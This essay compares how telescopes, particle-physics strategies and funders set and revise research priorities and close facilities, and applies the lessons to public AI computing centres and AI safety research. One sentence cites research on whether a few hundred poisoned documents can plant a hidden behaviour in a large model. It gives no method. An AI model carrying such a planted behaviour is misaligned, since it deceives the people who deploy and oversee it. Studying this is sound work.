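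The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI programmes in May 2024, before EuroHPC chose the first factories. It found that the Commission had coordinated poorly with member states and could not properly track what its AI investments achieved. Test facilities meant to help smaller companies adopt AI had also started late. These findings concern older schemes, but the factories depend on the same coordination between the EU and national governments.

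### What 16,000 projects show about overruns

Auditors look at a few projects closely. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and Copenhagen, has instead collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reports that 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average overrun differs enormously between types:

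| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share running over by at least 50% | Average overrun in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% | 103% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |

The 18% of IT projects that go badly wrong overrun by an average of 447%. This adds about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects (0.18 × 447), which is more than the whole average of 73%, so the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average. Giving every IT project 73% extra would waste money on most of them and still be too little for the worst. It makes more sense to hold the reserve centrally and release it to the few projects that need it, but that requires the power to move money between projects, a power UKRI suspended.

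Flyvbjerg attributes the order of the table to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels from a factory. The crew gets faster with practice, faults show up in the first few rows, and the finished part can produce electricity while work continues on the rest. A nuclear plant is mostly a single object that workers assemble on site over a decade and can't test until the end. A long project also has more time to run into a recession or an election, as Edinburgh's did in 2024.

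Flyvbjerg used the projects for which he could get data, not a random sample. Solar panels are simpler than reactors, so the table can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a familiar technology. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that many apparent overruns come from changes to a project after an early estimate, so they are weaker evidence of optimism than Flyvbjerg thinks.

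Building a supercomputer from identical parts saves time once somebody has found the faults in those parts. ARCHER2 consists of identical cabinets, but it was one of the first machines of its design and was 18 months late. Isambard-AI uses the same family of cabinets from the same maker, HPE, which had installed the design at many sites by 2024, and it was built quickly. A public centre in a hurry should therefore buy a design that is already running elsewhere and try new designs on a small test machine first.

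Governments could treat approval the same way. Lord Willetts, a former science minister who reviewed the department's business cases, recommended fewer and broader ones that each cover a whole programme of similar projects. With one approval for ten years of purchases, a centre could buy new chips every two or three years without having to justify the need for a supercomputer each time. UKRI could approve batches under £100 million on its own. Splitting a large purchase into small ones has long been a way to avoid scrutiny, but an independent review after each batch, with the power to stop the next, would address most of this concern. It would also take much less time than writing a new business case.

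## How facilities change course when the scientific questions change

If a government approved ten years of chip purchases at once, as Willetts suggested, the centre would still have to decide every year which research the chips should serve. Colliders and telescopes have long had this problem, because their owners can rarely alter the design once construction starts. The owners adapt mainly by holding regular competitions for facility time, asking the whole field to review its priorities every few years, and closing old facilities to pay for new ones.

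### Yearly competition on the James Webb Space Telescope

Astronomers found the first planet orbiting a Sun-like star in 1995. At about the same time, a committee was recommending that NASA build what became the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope's main purpose was to see the first galaxies, whose light the expansion of the universe has stretched into the infrared. *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (Hinkley and Sing, 2026) reports that the committee recognised that a telescope good enough for those galaxies would also be good for studying planets, but that planets did not drive the design.

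| Year | The telescope | Known planets around other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Committee's report | A handful |
| 2005–06 | Early construction; a 122-page overview gives two paragraphs to planets crossing their stars | Many dozens |
| 2013 | Europe delivers NIRSpec, one of the four instruments | About 1,000 |
| 2021 | Launch | Over 4,500 |
| 2024 | Third year of observing; planets and their formation get about a third of the time | Over 5,500 |

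In JWST's fifth year, which began in July 2026, the two planet categories got 14% and 13% of the observing time (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). Their combined 27% equals the share for the most distant galaxies, the subject the telescope's designers mainly had in mind.

This change came through the regular proposal process, without an official having to order it. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which runs the telescope, asks for proposals once a year and sends them to panels of astronomers by subject. Each panel starts with hours in proportion to what its applicants requested, so a subject gets more time as more people ask for it. Reviewers don't see the applicants' names, which probably helps newcomers. In 2026, 46% of the successful lead scientists had never led a project on the telescope.

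Competition for observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) has grown. Astronomers submitted 1,173 proposals for the first year, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. For the fifth, they requested 99,782 hours, 12.5 times the 8,009 they received. For the sixth, they submitted 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, 18 times the 7,700 available, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* page.

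### Why the telescope could take on a new subject

When a planet the size of Jupiter passes in front of a star like the Sun, it blocks about 1% of the star's light. A small amount of the remaining light passes through the edge of the planet's atmosphere, where water, methane and carbon dioxide each absorb particular infrared wavelengths. Astronomers can identify these gases by comparing how much light is lost at each wavelength. The atmosphere rarely blocks more than 0.1% of the star's light, so the telescope's sensitivity must stay steady to much better than that for hours. A large, cold, stable infrared telescope can do this well, and the search for faint galaxies already required one.

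The designers of NIRSpec, which splits light into its wavelengths, wanted mainly to record more than 100 distant galaxies at once. According to *The Near-Infrared Spectrograph (NIRSpec) on the James Webb Space Telescope I* (2022), they also tried from the beginning to keep it useful for other subjects. If a star drifts slightly behind a narrow slit, some of its light misses the opening, and the loss can look like a planet's signal. *The Near-Infrared Spectrograph (NIRSpec) on the James Webb Space Telescope IV* (Birkmann, Ferruit and colleagues, 2022) describes a wide square opening that the designers added specifically for long, precise measurements of bright stars. To keep a bright star's light from overfilling the pixels, the detector can also read out just a small strip of them, as often as every 0.14 seconds. Observers used this bright-star mode for 10.3% of the main observing time in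 the fifth year.

Astronauts can't replace JWST's instruments as they did Hubble's, but engineers can change how the instruments operate. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* lists four new ways of reading NIRSpec's detector that let astronomers study planets around brighter stars. According to the same page, another instrument has lost sensitivity at long wavelengths, and nobody can repair it. Hinkley and Sing expect the instruments to fail before the fuel runs out, which may take 20 years or more.

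The telescope is therefore a slightly lucky example. Hinkley and Sing think it might have looked much the same if its designers had wanted it mainly for studying planets. Competition can shift observing time only towards questions that the existing hardware can answer. An Earth-like planet is at least a billion times fainter than its star in visible light, while this telescope typically detects planets ten thousand to a million times fainter than their stars, in the infrared. Photographing an Earth-like planet beside its star in visible light therefore requires a new telescope, however the panels divide observing time.

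Open competition also works badly for some large projects. In 2023 STScI asked a working group how to use about 500 hours of JWST time that its director could award without the usual competition. Redfield, Batalha and colleagues (2024), in *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives*, proposed a survey to find out which rocky planets around small red stars have atmospheres. They worried that if the hottest planets had none, yearly panels would hesitate to approve the much longer observations needed for cooler ones, and the question would stay open for years. A single survey early in the telescope's life would settle it and leave time to follow up the best targets. The programme was under way by December 2025, according to Cowing (2026), in *JWST Users Committee Meeting*.

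### The European Strategy for Particle Physics

Particle physicists in Europe decide what to build next through a shared strategy, because yearly competitions can't settle that question. The CERN Council, the laboratory's governing body, first approved the strategy in 2006 and updated it in 2013, 2020 and 2026. The latest update began in March 2024. *Physics Briefing Book* (De Blas, Dunford and colleagues, 2025) counts 266 written submissions, from individuals to national communities, while heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) gives 263. More than 600 physicists debated them in Venice in June 2025. A smaller group drafted the recommendations over five days that December, and the Council adopted them unanimously on 22 May 2026.

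CERN Council's *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) names the Future Circular Collider as the preferred next machine. Its first stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles in a proposed 91-kilometre tunnel, producing large numbers of Higgs bosons under clean conditions. The fallback is a version about 15% cheaper to build, which could have two experiments instead of four, less powerful accelerating equipment, and no runs at the highest energy. CERN could reverse all of these cuts later if it found the money. The strategy does not rank the other alternatives, because the best substitute would depend on why the preferred plan had failed.

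The resolution describes the strategy as a scientific vision, which commits no government to paying for it. The first stage should cost about €16 billion. In *Regrouping for success*, Council president Fountas (2026) mentions €3 billion in a draft European Union budget and €860 million in private pledges, which together would cover less than a quarter of that cost. The Council aims to decide by 2028. The LHC will run until 2041, and the new machine could have its first beams five to seven years later.

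The response to the Higgs boson by this route has been slow. Physicists found the particle in 2012, and the 2020 review made a collider for studying it the top priority. The 2026 review chose the machine, which would start between 2046 and 2048, about 35 years after the discovery. The delay does little harm because the Higgs boson's properties will be the same in 2046, and physicists can measure them with the upgraded LHC in the meantime.

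### How dark energy changed the American list

American astronomers review their field every ten years in a decadal survey. The National Academies, which advise the US government, appoint a committee that collects papers from the whole field, gets independent cost estimates and publishes a ranked list of projects. NASA and NSF use the list to plan, and Congress uses it to judge their requests. The European review mainly chooses one collider for one laboratory, whereas a decadal survey has to rank ground and space telescopes that several agencies might pay for.

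In 1998 two teams studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and physicists named the unknown cause dark energy. The next decadal survey of astronomy, published in 2001, ranked the future James Webb telescope first. It also recommended a large X-ray observatory and LISA, a gravitational-wave detector in space, neither of them chiefly for studying dark energy. The 2010 survey ranked the new Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope, since renamed after the astronomer Nancy Grace Roman, first among large space missions. The telescope would measure dark energy by mapping many galaxies at once, and also search for planets. LISA and a successor to the proposed X-ray observatory came third and fourth.

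The discovery of dark energy came too late to reshape the 2001 list of priorities, so it took 12 years to reach the top of a list. The mid-decade review committee checks progress but does not usually redo the ranking. The committees may have been right to wait, since astronomers needed several years to confirm the result and work out which telescope would measure dark energy best.

### Closing old facilities

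A funder with a fixed budget can follow a new list only if it stops paying for something on an old one. Suppose each pound spent on construction adds *r* pounds to yearly running costs, and the funder never closes anything. Running costs then take a growing part of the budget *F*, and the money left for construction after *t* years is

F × e^(−r × t)

The Canadian government's evaluation put annual running costs at 10% to 30% of project cost. If the total budget is fixed and no facility closes, the money left for construction halves every seven years with running costs of 10%, and every three and a half years with running costs of 20%. If the funder instead closes each facility after *L* years, the share available for construction settles at 1/(1 + *r* × *L*), where *r* is the annual running cost as a fraction of project cost. With running costs of 10%, that share is a third of the budget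 if facilities last 20 years and half if they last ten.

The UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) faced this problem in 2026. Its budget will rise from £835 million to £842 million over the four years to the end of the spending period, which is a cut of about 7% in real terms if prices rise by 2% a year. Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee in June that the budget was flat and had not been cut, but would not cover the forecast cost of existing activities. The STFC had begun consulting researchers in October 2025 and had asked grant holders to consider different levels of funding. It promised to keep the number of postdoctoral researchers at about the 2025–26 level, so the savings would have to come from elsewhere, but it had not yet decided what to drop.

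Chapman also objected to the usual way of estimating the repair bill. The National Audit Office had counted the cost of restoring everything, but he said nobody should assume the country wants to keep every facility it paid for 20 years ago. He has a point, but a funder that is short of money also has an incentive to decide it no longer wants the buildings in the worst condition.

In 2012 the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) announced that it would stop funding the United Kingdom Infrared Telescope, a 3.8-metre telescope in Hawaii that had opened in 1979 and was still productive. It wanted the money for newer, larger telescopes that it shared with other countries. If nobody else had taken the telescope, the STFC would have had to remove it and restore the site. The University of Hawaii took ownership in 2014, and NASA has since paid for much of the observing, largely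 to track debris orbiting the Earth.

Transferring an old telescope to a new funder can also let it work on a newer question. A 2012 review for NSF recommended that the agency stop funding several older telescopes so that it could afford what the decadal survey had ranked highly. One was the 4-metre Mayall telescope in Arizona, which opened in 1973. The US Department of Energy took over its costs and fitted it with 5,000 small robots, each pointing an optical fibre at a galaxy. Since 2021 the telescope has been mapping galaxies to measure dark energy, which was unknown when the telescope was built.

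Public AI computers are easier to retire, because they become outdated in five or six years and cost little to remove. The programmes around them are harder to close. A support team for a type of chip that few researchers use, or a test set that every model passes, can last for years because it costs little and has a few loyal users.

### How often AI safety research needs new decisions

A researcher who has an idea at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between deadlines plus the time from the deadline to the start of work. If the interval is *C* months and the processing time is *D*, the average wait is

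W = C/2 + D

STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists a proposal deadline of 15 October 2025 for the James Webb telescope's fifth year, with observing starting on 1 July 2026. *D* is therefore eight and a half months, and the average wait is more than 14 months. The table compares this with three invented schemes for a computing centre, using METR's latest estimate that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

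| Scheme | Months between deadlines | Months from deadline to start | Average wait (months) | Growth in models' time horizon during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb telescope | 12 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 16-fold |
| Two calls a year | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Quarterly calls | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6-fold |
| Monthly calls for small projects | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.2-fold |

Astronomers studying galaxies can wait 14 months, but a safety researcher who wants to know why a new model misbehaves would usually find it replaced by then. In the autumn of 2026, METR had two new Anthropic models to test within three weeks. Most safety experiments are also short. The search for a fix to one model failure needed 75 chip-hours, and for a project of that size even a two-month wait is far longer than the work itself.

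But the last column exaggerates how fast the questions change. Models improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, but it was still worth asking whether a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a large model, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. For work like this, a yearly call is tolerable if awards last long enough to finish it.

A review by the whole field has to be much quicker than the European Strategy, whose 2026 update took 26 months, or about seven doublings of the time horizon. Particle physicists can work at this pace partly because they know what they will need, and the strategy even includes the claim that they can model their computing needs 50 years ahead. An AI centre would do better with a review that takes a few months, happens about every two years, and finishes before each large purchase. It should cover only decisions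 that last about two years, such as how to split money between chips and staff, how much memory the next machine needs, and which programmes to end. The centre can keep choosing experiments through its more frequent calls.

Facilities can also save time by accepting each other's reviews. CHEOPS, a small European space telescope that measures planets crossing their stars, has a monthly fast track that lets proposals connected with the James Webb and Hubble telescopes skip its own scientific review. A public AI computer could do the same for projects that a safety funder or the UK's AI Security Institute has already approved, checking only that their programs run.

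### Time held back for urgent work

Even monthly calls are too slow for some events, so many facilities reserve time for them. The James Webb telescope's panels approve some observations before anyone knows exactly when or where they will happen. For example, a team may propose to observe an asteroid that threatens the Earth and use the hours only if one appears. In the fifth year, the panels accepted seven of 94 such proposals, for 292 hours, or 3.6% of the total.

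Existing AI facilities hold time back in different ways:

- On Isambard-AI, the AI Security Institute has priority, and start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI fund have dedicated time.
- EuroHPC offers companies, mainly smaller ones, a "fast lane" on its AI-oriented supercomputers, with a decision in days on requests of up to 50,000 chip-hours.
- Oak Ridge, which ran Summit, gives about 60% of its largest machine to a yearly competition and about 20% to the Department of Energy's priorities. The laboratory can award the rest at any time of year.

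These arrangements mix two purposes. A government's favoured users get their time every week regardless of urgency, while an emergency reserve should be free when an emergency comes. The clearest example of emergency use is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium of March 2020, in which American agencies, universities and companies offered time on their supercomputers and volunteers reviewed proposals within days. Its organisers had to improvise, although many of the machines already had discretionary time available.

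A reserve for AI safety could be small. Five per cent of Isambard-AI is about 270 chips, which provide nearly 46,000 chip-hours a week. By the estimates given earlier for safety experiments, that is enough to put a trillion-parameter open-weight model through METR's usual number of runs more than 100 times, or to repeat the five-size comparison of safety fixes about nine times. Until an urgent project needs the reserved chips, other researchers can use them for jobs that save their progress often and can be interrupted.

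The reserve would help most when a company releases an open-weight model with a worrying new ability. If the problem is in a closed model, researchers usually have more trouble getting the developer's permission than getting chips. A reserve also needs a rule for what counts as urgent, and someone who can apply it over a weekend. Without such a rule, ministers and directors will probably use the reserve for whatever they currently favour. If every priority had an end date, they would at least have to argue for it again.

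### The case against steering too often

Each competition takes researchers' time. If every team spent just one person-week on its proposal, the 2,930 proposals for the James Webb telescope's fifth year took about 64 person-years of work, for less than one year of observing. More than 500 astronomers then reviewed them. For the sixth year, STScI simplified the review of many smaller proposals and warned applicants that it might require them to review others' proposals the following year. AI tools probably make proposals easier to write, which will make this problem worse. A computing centre that held a full competition every quarter could easily spend more effort on choosing experiments than on running them.

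Frequent changes of priority also stop long projects from finishing. Suppose a centre reviews its projects every quarter and drops a fifth of them each time in favour of newer ones. After a year, 41% of the original projects remain, and after two years only 17%. The survivors might be the best projects, but those odds could discourage a young researcher from starting a two-year project. Some important safety work has to be slow, such as using the same test to track a failure across several generations of models.

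Much of this harm comes from cancelling awards, and a centre can change direction without cancelling any. STScI reserves about 20% of each year's time to finish observations from earlier years, and the panels' latest views affect only new awards. In the fifth year it also invited proposals that need repeated observations over up to five years, and accepted several, including studies of Uranus and Neptune. A computing centre could also guarantee what it has promised, keep awards short by default, and give a few long ones to projects that need them.

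Reopening the choice of a machine as large as a collider is expensive. Some of CERN's member states asked for an analysis of alternatives to satisfy their finance ministries, and CERN's managers agreed to do one on paper. According to Fountas, the Council refused to develop the alternatives in parallel with the preferred design. Engineers can't finish five designs at once, and a government is unlikely to promise money for a machine that might change next year. The LHC's supporters relied on the same firmness to win its approval. But if the 2028 decision goes against the full machine, the only developed fallback will be a slightly cheaper version of it.

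The reasons for sticking to a plan are much weaker at an AI centre. Unlike a collider, it doesn't need foreign governments to build its magnets, and researchers can move from one experiment to another on the same chips in an afternoon. A subtler drawback of changing direction often is that people follow whatever is popular. The telescope's panels get hours in proportion to demand, so a crowded subject gets more time even if its extra proposals are no better than those in a quiet one. An AI centre that copied this rule would give more and more of its chips to whichever model or failure everyone was discussing. It could instead set aside a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, for subjects with few applicants, and judge after a year or two whether the work was worth more than another study of the latest model.
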